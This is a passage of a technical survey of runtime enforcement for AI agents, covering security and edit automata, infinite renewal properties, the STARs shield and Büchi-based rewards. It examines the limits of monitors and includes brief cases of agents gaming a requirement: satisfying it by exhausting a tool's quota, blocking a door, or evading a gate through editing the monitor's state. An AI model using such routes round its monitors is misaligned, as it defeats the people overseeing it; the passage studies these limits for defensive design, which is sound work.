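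A gate can reject one step and let the program try another instead of halting the program, as ContrAgent and Agent-C do. This lets an agent carry on with its other work, though Schneider found that it does not expand the set of enforceable rules.

### Security automata

Schneider calls the machines that recognize enforceable rules security automata, and they are a class of Büchi automata. A security automaton needs no accepting set, because it rejects a run only when it has no transition for the next step. The automaton for "never send a message after reading a file" has two states. In "nothing read", every step is possible, and reading a file leads to "file read". In "file read", sending has no transition. The gate runs this automaton alongside the program and halts the program when its next step has no transition.

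The two-state automaton for G(req → F done) has a transition for every letter in both states, so it would never halt an agent if used as a security automaton.

Several security automata can run side by side, and a step goes ahead only if all of them allow it. An operator can therefore add a rule without rewriting the others. Defining the steps is difficult. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hidden deep in the system, and that the rule must cover them all. An agent with access to a terminal could send one with an email tool, a web request or a script it has just written. Enforcement also fails if the agent can edit the automaton's stored state.

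### Holding actions back until they are safe

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced monitors that can change a program's sequence of actions as well as halt the program. Their theory at first covered only programs that eventually stop. They extended it to endless runs in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

An edit automaton sits between the program and the outside world. It reads the next action the program wants to take and makes one of two moves:

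- It suppresses the action, so that nothing reaches the outside world, and goes on to the next one.
- It inserts an action of its own choice into the output, and then looks at the program's action again.

An edit automaton lets an action through by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original. It halts the program by suppressing every action from then on. It can therefore do whatever a security automaton can.

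Enforcement must be sound, meaning the output is always valid, and transparent, meaning every valid run comes out unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could satisfy most rules by blocking every action.

Suppose a shopping agent must pay for every item it takes. A finite run is valid if it ends with nothing unpaid. The monitor holds actions back whenever the run so far is invalid, and releases them together once a payment makes it valid:

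| Agent's action | Monitor releases | Monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| browse | browse | nothing |
| take | nothing | take |
| browse | nothing | take, browse |
| pay | take, browse, pay | nothing |
| take | nothing | take |

If the agent stops here, the second item never leaves the shop. A gate that can only halt would have to decide at each "take" whether a payment would follow. The edit automaton avoids that decision by letting the agent continue as if it had the item. Databases use the same method for transactions, recording the intended changes and carrying them out only when the transaction is complete.

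### Infinite renewal

On endless runs, this method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A property is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

σ is valid ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are valid.

If infinitely many prefixes are valid, the monitor keeps releasing the actions it holds and eventually releases them all. If only finitely many are valid, the output ends with the last valid prefix, which is a valid finite run. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any such property, provided that the empty run is valid and a program can decide whether any given finite run is valid.

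Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, because a valid run has only valid prefixes and an invalid run has only finitely many valid prefixes. Some liveness properties are also infinite renewal properties, such as "an agent that does anything must eventually write an audit record". "The agent eventually stops" is not one, because every finite run satisfies it, so an endless run has infinitely many valid prefixes but is still invalid. A monitor can only enforce a stronger rule in its place, such as a step limit.

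This boundary has one exception. If only one valid continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can output the rest of the run itself. This rarely applies to agents, because their work usually has more than one acceptable continuation.

For programs that always stop, the condition on infinite runs doesn't matter, and the 2003 report shows that edit automata can enforce every property of finite runs. A monitor could hold back everything an agent does in a session until no task is open. The proof guarantees that the monitor preserves valid runs, but not that it handles invalid ones well. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found that the automaton constructed in the proof behaves differently from the one Ligatti and colleagues had drawn for their shopping example.

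In one test run, a customer takes one apple, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes them. The drawn automaton issues a warning and allows the two-apple purchase. The constructed one outputs nothing, because no later prefix is valid after the unpaid apple. The definition of enforcement permits this, since it requires only that the output for an invalid run be valid. If an agent abandons one task and then completes 50 others, a monitor of this kind would hold back all 50. An operator who wants something better has to specify separately what should happen after a failure.

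### The link to Büchi acceptance

As the first section described, deterministic Büchi automata can express properties of the form "infinitely many prefixes of the run belong to R", where a finite automaton recognizes R. An infinite renewal property has this form, with R as the set of valid finite runs. So if a deterministic finite automaton recognizes the valid finite runs, the same automaton with the same accepting states recognizes the valid infinite runs when used as a Büchi automaton.

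The Büchi automaton for G(req → F done) has two states, "clear" and "owed", and "clear" is the accepting one. The edit automaton holds actions back while the Büchi automaton is in "owed" and releases them when it returns to "clear". If the Büchi automaton visits "clear" infinitely often, the edit automaton releases actions infinitely often.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, note that infinite renewal properties are the same as the "response" properties in an older classification of temporal properties. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010), in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, use that classification to compare monitoring with enforcement. They treat each requirement as a pair, with one part for finite runs and one for infinite runs.

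The link also rules out some requirements, such as "if other agents and tools always respond, the agent finishes its tasks". No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this requirement, so it isn't an infinite renewal property, whichever finite runs count as valid. To enforce it, a monitor would have to allow an agent not to finish if its call never gets an answer, but the monitor can't detect at any point that the answer will never come.

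Even where enforcement works, it has an odd effect on an agent that stalls. The monitor can't make the agent finish, so it holds back the req and everything after it. The output contains no unfinished task because the acceptance never took effect. That is a good result for a purchase, where the shop keeps its goods. It is a poor one for a user who is waiting for a bug fix. (Making the agent more likely to finish requires changing the probabilities of its actions, as the shield in the next section does.)

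### Two overlapping tasks

This method fails for the busy agent from the section on behavioral programming, which finishes every task but always has another one open. Let r1 and r2 mean that the agent accepts a task of type 1 or type 2, and d1 and d2 that it finishes one. Ligatti and colleagues describe a run of this form for a program that opens and closes two resources:

| Step | Action | Open tasks | Number of actions held |
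|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | r2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | d1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | r1 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 5 | d2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | r2 | 1 and 2 | 6 |
| 7 | d1 | 2 | 7 |

Steps 4 to 7 repeat forever. The run is valid, but the monitor releases actions only when no obligation is pending, which never happens. After a million steps, it is still holding all million actions.

No edit automaton can avoid this. The agent might stop after any step, so the output must never contain an open task. Since the whole run is valid, transparency also requires the output to be a prefix of it, and the only prefix without an open task is the empty one.

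Finite runs are the obstacle. On infinite runs, a deterministic Büchi automaton can express this requirement, as the counter construction for behavioral programs showed. That automaton reaches an accepting state at step 3 and at every fourth step after that. A monitor could release its held actions at those steps and would eventually output the whole run. But the release at step 3 includes r2 without d2. If the agent then stopped or abandoned task 2, that task would stay unfinished in the output. This monitor is sound only if the operator accepts some finite runs that end with a task open.

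Another solution is to reorder the actions. Ligatti and colleagues also give a looser definition of transparency, which lets the monitor replace a valid run with an equivalent one. The 2003 report gives the example of opening two files, where the order may not matter. If the two task types are independent in this sense, a monitor can hold the actions of each type separately. It releases r1 and d1 together at step 3, r2 and d2 at step 5, and the next r1 and d1 at step 7, so nothing is owed after any release. This fails if the work on one task uses something that the other produces.

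### Agents that need an answer before they continue

Edit automata depend on a program continuing to produce actions while the monitor suppresses the earlier ones. An agent that calls tools usually can't do this, because it needs the results of one call, such as a search, to decide what to do next. Suppose the shopping agent needs an order number before it can pay. The monitor holds the order until the payment arrives, and the agent waits for the order number, so neither can continue. The monitor could make up a number, but the agent would then pay for an order that doesn't exist.

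Ligatti and colleagues recognized this limitation. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and then use the real reply to determine whether the email should go out. Delay can also change what an action does. If a monitor holds a flight booking for an hour, the price may rise before the booking goes through.

The 2003 report also considers monitors that must pass on each action of a valid run before they read the next. It describes this as usually the right standard for interactive programs that need a return value before they can continue. When a program may attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata that work this way enforce exactly the safety properties, for the same reason as gates that halt. The monitor must pass on a req immediately because a done may follow, but if the agent stops before the done, the output is invalid. Under this standard, a monitor that can edit therefore enforces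 no more properties than one that can only halt when the agent needs each result immediately.

Holding back an agent's actions still works if the agent can get real results from a place that the monitor controls. A coding agent can work in a private copy of the code, where its edits take effect and its tests really run. The monitor merges the copy into the shared code only when the tests pass, so half-finished work never reaches anyone else. Ligatti and colleagues mention virtual machines as a way to do this. This approach doesn't help with a call to a bank or a message to a customer, because those take effect outside the copy.

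Later models require every action to return a result. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors in this setting can enforce all safety properties and others, including some nontrivial liveness properties. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, call such monitors mandatory results automata and let them change results as well as actions. So having to return results to the agent doesn't by itself limit a monitor to enforcing safety properties. Which properties it can enforce depends on how much it may change or add.

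### Actions a monitor can see but not prevent

Some events happen whatever the monitor does. Schneider noted that halting can't enforce a time limit in seconds, though it is a safety property, because stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) develops this observation into a general theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by stopping the program, and ones it can only observe.

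Two of their rules show the difference. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks of the clock, but it can enforce the rule by preventing the login. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run is still valid, but a fourth tick makes it invalid. The monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't prevent that tick.

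Basin and colleagues give an exact condition for when a monitor that can only halt an agent can enforce a policy. Every violation must occur at an action the monitor can prevent, and no valid continuation may exist after it. The empty run must also be valid, and a program must be able to decide which finite runs have a valid continuation. For a deterministic automaton, it is easy to check whether any state has an event that the monitor can only observe and that leads to rejection. The problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic finite automata and LTL formulas, EXPSPACE-complete for LTL formulas with time limits, and undecidable for automata with a stack.

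This affects how an operator should define req. Basing it on the user's message, as the previous section recommended, stops an agent from avoiding an obligation by never calling the tool that accepts tasks. But it also makes the obligation harder to enforce, because a monitor can't undo a user's message. Blocking the message before it reaches the agent would only leave the user without an answer. A monitor can therefore no longer enforce the stronger rule "never accept a task", and an edit automaton can no longer hide an acceptance until the work is complete.

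Khoury and Hallé refine the division by asking separately whether a monitor can block an action and whether it can perform the action itself:

| Kind of action | Monitor can block it | Monitor can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Insertable | no | yes | adding a delay before a request |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

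To hold an action back and release it later, a monitor must be able both to block the action and to perform it on the program's behalf. Khoury and Hallé therefore restate the renewal condition so that the monitor may hold back a stretch of the run only if it can both block and perform every action in that stretch. A monitor that could block every action but perform none could enforce only safety properties.

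Their email example doesn't contradict Ligatti and colleagues, who call sending an email unsuppressible, because the two papers use the word differently. A monitor can easily stop an email from going out, but it can't do that and still get the agent a genuine reply.

### Inserting a fallback

The monitor can also insert actions that the agent has not chosen. In the 2003 report's example, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket either before or after they board. If a passenger tries to board without having shown a ticket, the monitor first shows the driver one on the passenger's behalf. If the passenger also shows a ticket later, the effect is the same as showing it once.

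The example works because the monitor can do what the rule requires and repeating it does no harm. Finishing an agent's task is different. In the formal model, done is an action like any other, so an edit automaton could insert it whenever a task is open. In practice this would only add a false report of success. If the monitor could write the missing code or resolve the customer's complaint, the agent would be unnecessary. A monitor may be unable to perform even a simple action. Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack a secret key that the action requires.

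As a fallback, a monitor can issue a refund, cancel a booking or hand the task to a person. To use these fallbacks, the operator has to weaken the requirement to G(req → F (done ∨ fallback)), meaning that every accepted task ends in completion or a fallback. The monitor can then pass every action on immediately and keep a list of open tasks. The agent gets real results, and overlapping tasks cause no trouble because the monitor doesn't hold any actions back.

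The monitor is still an edit automaton, which by definition acts only when the program attempts an action. If the agent tries to end its session with two tasks open, the monitor can insert two handovers and then let the session end. After a crash, the agent attempts nothing further, so the monitor can't insert anything unless the surrounding software supplies an event, such as a notice that the agent's process has ended. The 2003 report describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate tool adds file-closing code to every program. A monitor can then safely let a file stay open for a while, because the program will close it before it exits.

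An agent that keeps making harmless calls neither crashes nor ends its session, so only a deadline can trigger the fallback. The monitor can't enforce a deadline measured in minutes by blocking actions, because it can't stop the clock. It can enforce one with a fallback if it receives the clock ticks and acts before the last tick. If a refund takes two minutes to process, the monitor has to start it at least two minutes before the deadline.

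The type of fallback determines what the user can count on. A refund settles the obligation once the money arrives, but handing the task to a person only creates a new obligation, since that person must also finish it eventually. A monitor has even less control over a person than over an agent.

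## Steering a trained policy towards completion: the STARs shield

A monitor that holds back an agent's actions can stop an abandoned task from taking effect, but the task remains unfinished. Getting more tasks finished requires changing what the agent chooses. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which adjust the probabilities with which a trained agent picks its actions. The longer the agent goes without taking a step towards completion, the more likely that step becomes. The method works for any ω-regular property and treats the trained policy as a black box, using only the probability that the policy gives to each available action at each step.

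### Shields before STARs

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware. One example is a traffic light controller at a crossing. If the controller is about to show green to both roads, the shield turns at least one light red in the same time step. The shield can't halt the controller or insert or delete time steps, so it has less freedom than an edit automaton.

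*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shielding to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield must keep the agent out of every state from which it can no longer avoid a safety violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

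Both of these shields enforce only safety properties, and so do most later ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes safety as the typical use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that computes the risk of every action and hides the risky ones from the agent, for example to keep it out of lava in a grid world. Such a shield would not interfere with an agent that stands still forever, because that agent stays out of the lava.

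### Combining the agent's world with the automaton

STARs needs a map of where each action can lead. Suppose a bug-fixing agent works in a program with a menu, an editor and a logout button. It can open the editor only while a task is open, and no requests arrive after it logs out. The requirement is G(req → F done), where done means that the agent submits a fix.

The two-state automaton tracks whether a task is open, which the map alone doesn't show. The product construction therefore pairs each place in the program with an automaton state, "clear" or "owed". When the agent acts, the place changes according to the map, and the automaton state changes according to how the automaton reads that step. The agent meets the requirement if and only if it is in a "clear" pair infinitely often.

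| Pair | Action | Possible next pairs | Role in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| menu, clear | check messages | menu, clear; menu, owed | free |
| menu, clear | log out | logged out, clear | free |
| menu, owed | check messages | menu, owed | free |
| menu, owed | log out | logged out, owed | unsafe |
| menu, owed | open editor | editor, owed | live |
| editor, owed | keep editing | editor, owed | free |
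| editor, owed | submit | menu, clear | live |

The automaton has to be deterministic, and deterministic Büchi automata can't express every ω-regular property, so Anand and colleagues use a parity condition for the general case. A parity condition gives each state a number and accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi condition is the special case where accepting states get a 2 and all other states get a 1.

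The next step is to solve a game on the product. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks among the possible results. The winning region is the set of pairs from which the agent can meet the requirement. In the example, it contains every pair except "logged out, owed", from which the agent can never submit anything.

Anand and colleagues offer two versions of the game. In the "sure" version, the environment is an opponent, and the agent must succeed whatever the environment does. In the "almost sure" version, the environment is random, and the agent must succeed with probability one. Suppose automatic tests can reject a submission and send the agent back to the editor. An opponent could reject every submission, so an agent with an open task would have no way to win. If each submission has at least some fixed chance of passing, the agent wins almost surely by continuing to submit.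 The method works without knowing the size of that chance, but the chance must be greater than zero. If the bug is too hard for the agent, every submission fails, and the map is wrong to include a chance of passing.

As with behavioral programs, an agent can avoid dead ends and still never finish. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that only keeps the agent inside the winning region. They state that their shield keeps liveness achievable but doesn't enforce it. In the example, the shield would only stop the agent from logging out with a task open.

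### The three parts of a strategy template

An ordinary solution to the game is a single strategy, such as "always open the editor, then always submit". Forcing that on a trained policy would throw away most of what it has learned. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, showed how to describe infinitely many winning strategies at once with three kinds of local rule:

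- The agent must never take an unsafe action. These are the actions that can lead out of the winning region.
- The agent may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a live group offers an action, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

A Büchi requirement produces only unsafe actions and live groups. The algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the accepting pairs. In the example, submitting leads from "editor, owed" directly to a clear pair, so it forms the first live group. Opening the editor leads from "menu, owed" to a pair that the first group already covers, so it forms the second. The template therefore contains a route to completion, but it doesn't specify when the agent should take each step.

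Co-live actions are useful for requirements of the form "eventually stop doing this". For example, an operator who wants a research agent to eventually stop searching and write up its results could make "search" co-live.

Templates are also easy to combine. To add a requirement, one computes its template separately and merges it with the existing one. If the templates conflict, for instance because one requirement makes an action live and another makes it co-live, the algorithm has to recompute them. The algorithm may miss a solution that exists, although it found the whole winning region in each of 1,400 benchmark games.

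A template doesn't describe every winning strategy. Suppose the agent can also pass a bug to a colleague, who either fixes it or hands it back, and the agent fixes whatever comes back. This strategy finishes every task, but if the colleague fixes every bug, the agent is at "menu, owed" infinitely often without ever opening the editor, which breaks the rule for that live group. STARs would then push the agent to fix some bugs itself.

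### How the shield changes the probabilities

For each live group, STARs counts how many times the agent has been in a state where the group offers an action since it last took an action from the group. Let n be this count, and let μ(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a. The shield then works in four steps:

1. It gives each unsafe action a weight of 0.
2. It gives each live action the weight μ(a) + γn, where γ is a setting that controls how hard the shield pushes. A co-live action gets μ(a) minus γ for every time the agent has ever used it, and all other actions keep μ(a).
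3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and removes every action whose share is at or below a threshold θ.
4. It rescales what remains, and the agent picks its action from the result.

Suppose the agent is in the editor with a task open. Its policy submits with probability 0.01 and keeps editing with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the probability of submitting rises as follows:

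| Visits without submitting (n) | Weight of "submit" | Weight of "keep editing" | Probability of submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 50.5% |
| 50 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 83.5% |
| 187 | 18.71 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 188 | 18.81 | 0.99 | 100% |

In the last row, the share of "keep editing" is 0.99/19.8, or exactly 0.05, so the shield removes it and the agent submits on its 189th visit at the latest. Without the threshold, "keep editing" would always have some small probability, so a run on which the agent never submits would remain possible. Anand and colleagues prove that n never exceeds (1/θ − 1)/γ, or 1 if that is larger. With these settings the bound is 190, whatever probabilities the policy starts with.

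The agent will almost never come close to that limit. It submits after about five visits on average, compared with 100 without the shield, and the chance that it still hasn't submitted after ten visits is about 3 percent.

As a side effect, the threshold can also block live actions. In the first row, submitting has a probability of 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the agent can't submit on its first visit. With a smaller γ of 0.001, the same threshold would block submission for the first 43 visits. Lowering θ to 0.005 avoids this, but with γ = 0.1 it raises the limit from 188 visits to 1,970. The threshold also has to suit the number of actions. If an agent chooses among 30 equally likely actions, each has a probability of about 0.033, and a threshold of 0.05 would remove them all.

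The limit applies to each live group separately, so the limits can multiply in a job with several stages. If the agent can close the editor without submitting, it may need up to 190 visits to the menu for each visit to the editor, and up to 190 visits to the editor before it submits, which is about 36,000 visits to the menu in the worst case. With ten stages and a way back at each, the worst case is about 6 × 10²² visits. A proven bound on the wait can therefore be useless in practice for a long job, even if the typical wait is short.

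### Why a shield can do what a gate can't

Ray shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) that Schneider's limit to safety properties also holds for gates that check the tool calls of language-model agents. No gate that decides before each irreversible call can enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm".

STARs gets around this in two ways. First, it assumes that the agent acts at every step, and it can make that action a live one. In Schneider's model, by contrast, a program may stop. Second, it drops the condition that every valid run must stay unchanged. An agent that would have submitted on its 500th visit meets the requirement, but the shield makes it submit earlier.

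In the sure version, STARs therefore enforces a stronger requirement than the original. "Submit within 189 visits to the editor" has a deadline, so it is a safety property. STARs starts steering the policy after the first missed opportunity, whereas the gate with a countdown could act only when one step was left. The live groups specify which action comes next at each stage.

### What the theorems guarantee

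Anand and colleagues prove several theorems about the shielded policy. In the table, ε is any positive number, however small.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Every run meets the requirement (in the almost sure version, with probability one) | The run starts in the winning region, γ and θ are above zero, and the policy gives every action some probability |
| Each history of a given length that could still lead to success loses less than ε of its probability | γ and θ are small enough for that length |
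| The average change to the action probabilities stays below ε | As above, and the template has only live groups |
| Discounted reward falls by less than ε | γ and θ are small enough, and the winning region contains every state |
| Average reward falls by less than ε | As above, every state is reachable from every other, and the requirement is a Büchi condition |

The first guarantee doesn't cover policies that always pick the same action in a given state, but adding a little randomness to such a policy makes it qualify. The last guarantee extends to parity conditions if the agent can get from every state with an odd number to one with a higher even number.

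The example doesn't meet the conditions for the reward guarantees, because "logged out, owed" is a losing state. The operator could train the policy with an ordinary safety shield that keeps it inside the winning region. This satisfies the condition for discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight. For average reward, the operator would also have to remove the logout button, since an agent that has logged out can't come back.

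The reachability condition is needed because an agent that can always return to where it earns the most loses little reward on average by leaving to finish a task, provided it does so rarely. The weakness of the guarantee is that the shield keeps the reward high by delaying tasks. With γ = 0.001 and θ = 0.005, the probability of submitting is still only 2 percent after ten visits, and the limit is 197,000 visits. The theorems guarantee that some settings meet the requirement and that some settings keep almost all the reward, but not that an agent can finish promptly and still earn nearly as much as before.

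Anand and colleagues also point out that, in the setting of the last theorem, the original policy already meets the requirement with probability one. If every action has some chance of being chosen at every step and every state is reachable from every other, the agent will reach the accepting states again and again by accident. The agent from the first section, with its 1 percent chance of finishing at each step, is an example. The shield makes such agents finish far more often, and its sure version also prevents them from putting it off forever.

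### FactoryBot and the lunar lander

The main experiment measures how often the agent finishes and how much reward it loses by doing so. In FactoryBot, a robot moves around a square grid with random walls. Its policy maximizes the average reward it collects in one part of the grid, but the robot must visit another part, the target region, infinitely often. This requirement corresponds to GF done.

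Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids, each between 5 and 13 cells wide. In 189 of them, the rewards were far from the target region (70 to 90 percent of the grid's width), and in the other 194 they were close (10 to 20 percent). The robot took 100,000 steps in each grid. For comparison, they also ran a simple alternative that only makes the policy more random, so the robot reaches the target region by wandering.

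At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the target region much more often than the wandering robot, which visited it very rarely however much reward it gave up. With STARs, a higher γ brought more visits and less reward, and both effects were stronger when the rewards were far from the target. Anand and colleagues report these results as curves averaged over many grids, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

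Random wandering is also an easy baseline to beat. The researchers couldn't test STARs against the two most similar shields because their software wasn't accessible. The test environment is simple too, with at most 169 grid cells, a complete map, and a robot that always has access to its location.

A second test used a simulated lunar lander with a policy that touches down safely but not always on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes but can't make the craft land on the pad, so the researchers used STARs. The lander moves through continuous space, which they divided into a grid to get a finite map. They provide recordings of landings with and without the STARs shield but no success rates, so this test shows only that the method can run on such a problem.

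### Changing the shield while the agent works

Because STARs never alters the policy, an operator can change γ during a run. A robot with a full battery can follow its trained policy, and when the battery runs low, a higher γ sends it to the charging station. An operator could likewise start a task with a low γ and raise it as the customer grows impatient. STARs can also take on new requirements during a run, as long as the agent is then in the combined winning region, and it can handle actions becoming unavailable.

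Permanent failures in the environment are harder to handle. "If the tools keep responding, the agent finishes its tasks" is an ω-regular property, so STARs can enforce it. But the agent can also satisfy it by making a tool stop responding, for example by using up its quota, and once a single tool fails for good, the agent meets the requirement whatever it does. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) addresses both problems. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot must keep visiting every room as long as every door keeps opening, so it can meet the requirement without cleaning anything by blocking one door forever.

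Krishna and colleagues restrict the robot to strategies that leave the environment able to do its part. For each set of doors that might keep opening, they compute in advance one such strategy that reaches as many rooms as those doors allow. While the robot works, a monitor for each door estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the door is to keep opening forever, and the robot uses these estimates to choose its strategy. Each estimate converges to the right answer if the gaps between openings have an upper limit, even an unknown one, though it is never final. In their benchmarks, the robot settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. The number of strategies doubles with every assumption, so an agent that relies on ten tools would need 1,024.

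### Which conditions a language-model agent can meet

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on robots and landers, not on language models. The method needs four things, and how many of them a language-model agent can provide depends on where it works:

| STARs needs | Agent on the open web | Agent in a fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| A known graph of where each action can lead | No, because pages change and nobody has a list of them | Yes, if the operator defines the stages and the steps between them |
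| A visible current state | Often not, for example whether a seller has really shipped an order | Yes for the stage of the task, but not for the quality of the work |
| A start inside the winning region | Nobody can check this without the graph | The operator can check it in advance, if the graph is right |
| A finite list of actions | No, because the agent can type any text and open any address | Yes for the choice of tool, but not for what the agent writes into it |

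Ray similarly points out that shields in general assume a finite model and facts that a program can check reliably, whereas the actions of tool-using agents carry unlimited data and may have to be judged by a fallible model.

Learning the graph from experience is only a partial solution. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) works without a given model, but its requirements are safety properties. Georgescu and colleagues note that such shields typically offer strong guarantees only once the learned model is accurate enough. A wrong graph also does more harm to a liveness shield than to a safety shield, because if the graph contains a route to completion that doesn't exist, the liveness shield will push the agent harder and harder towards a dead end.

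The conditions are realistic in a fixed workflow, such as a refund desk. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the purchase, and then either pays the refund or explains why it can't. A ticket system records the stage, and the agent has a few tools at each stage. The shield could stop the agent from endlessly looking up the same purchase.

The policy's probabilities may be harder to get, since a company that rents a model may see only its output. The shield can work without them if a state has one live action and no unsafe or co-live actions. In that case, adding γn to the live action's weight and rescaling is the same as taking that action with probability γn/(1 + γn) and otherwise letting the model choose. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10, the shield submits with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the choice to the model, which submits with probability 0.01. The total probability of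 submitting is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50.5 percent, as in the table. A fixed limit on n can replace the threshold.

A more serious problem is that the shield makes the agent call "submit" but doesn't improve the fix it submits. An agent that has kept editing because its fix doesn't work yet will submit the broken version. If the task only counts as done when the tests pass, the agent submits, fails and returns to the editor, and the shield keeps pushing it to try again. The shield helps an agent that hesitates too long or gets distracted, but not one that can't solve the problem.

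If the operator also accepts a handover to a person, as in the previous section, the agent always has a way to meet the requirement, even for a bug it can't fix. But STARs adds the same γn to every live action in a state. If submitting and handing over are both live in the editor, the choice between them gets closer to an even split the longer the task stays open. An operator who wants the agent to try first could leave the handover out of the live group until a set number of submissions have failed.

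## Training on a Büchi objective: reward from an automaton

STARs adjusts an already trained policy, and it needs to know where each action can lead. An operator could instead use reinforcement learning to train the policy on the requirement itself, without that knowledge. But reinforcement learning needs rewards for individual steps, and no single step decides whether a Büchi automaton accepts a run. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by computing a reward from the automaton. Their method is model-free, meaning that the learner tries actions and tracks how well they turn out, without estimating the probabilities in its environment.

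### Why a reward for each finished task fails

The obvious reward is 1 for every done. Suppose there is always another task waiting, the requirement is GF done, and a bug-fixing agent makes one choice at the start:

- It can test its fixes. It then finishes a task at every second step, forever.
- It can skip the tests. With probability 0.8 this goes well, and it finishes a task at every step, forever. With probability 0.2 an early mistake locks it out of the system, and it never finishes anything.

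Testing meets the requirement with probability 1, and skipping with probability only 0.8. But with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count 1 percent less than the one before, testing earns about 50 and skipping earns 80, so training picks skipping, which may never finish. No other discount factor helps, because skipping always earns 80 percent of the reward for finishing a task at every step, and testing earns less than half. Hahn and colleagues give a grid example where discounted reward fails in the same way, and show that rewarding the long-run average number of accepting steps fails there too.

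### Ending the run at random

Their construction starts from the product of the environment and the automaton, as STARs does. It marks transitions, rather than states, as accepting, so in the example every step with done is accepting. The operator picks a number ζ between 0 and 1. At each accepting transition, the training run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it ends. Otherwise the run continues. There are no other rewards and no discount, so a policy's expected reward is the probability that its run ends.

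A run with infinitely many accepting transitions ends with probability one, because the probability of surviving n of them is ζⁿ, which goes to zero. A run with no accepting transitions never ends and earns nothing. Testing therefore scores 1 and skipping scores 0.8, whatever ζ is, so the agent learns to test. Speed no longer affects the score, so an agent that finishes one task every thousand steps would also score 1.

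The value of ζ matters when an agent can finish some tasks and then get stuck. Suppose one policy finishes ten tasks and never finishes another. A second policy depends on a server that works forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise never works. The second is better, since the first never meets the requirement, but the first can still collect the reward during its ten tasks:

| ζ | Score of the policy that gets stuck | Score of the policy that needs the server | Policy chosen |
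|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | the wrong one |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 | the right one |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.5 | the right one |

Here ζ has to exceed 0.933. If the first policy got stuck after a thousand tasks, ζ would have to exceed 0.9993. Hahn and colleagues prove that a large enough ζ always exists, but how large depends on the environment's probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If some policy meets the requirement with probability one, every ζ works, because only such a policy can score 1.

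That is true of exact scores, but learned scores are estimates. In one experiment, an agent had to choose between two paths. One had many accepting transitions but ended in a dead end, while the other had none but led to a region where the agent could satisfy the requirement forever. With a low ζ, Q-learning (a standard model-free algorithm) rated the two paths equally good after 20,000 training runs. The agent chose correctly only when ζ was high enough.

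A high ζ delays the reward. At 0.9999, an agent finishes 10,000 tasks on average before it sees any. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that rewards in the earlier construction come very late, and they propose an equivalent of a "biased discount". In a version of this idea, the learner gets a small reward at every accepting transition, and the discount applies only at those transitions. If the reward is 1 − ζ and the discount is ζ, a run that keeps finishing tasks still earns 1 in total, no matter how long it waits between them.

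The 2018 experiments covered 21 models with 3 to 122 states, and the learned probabilities agreed with those from an exact checker. In 19 of the models, the best policy met the requirement with probability one, so the experiments mostly tested the case in which the theory puts no condition on ζ.

### Requirements that need a guess

GF done has a deterministic Büchi automaton, but some useful requirements don't. For example, FG ¬search, which requires the research agent from the previous section to eventually stop searching, has none for the same reason that stalling has none.

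A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can. It has two parts:

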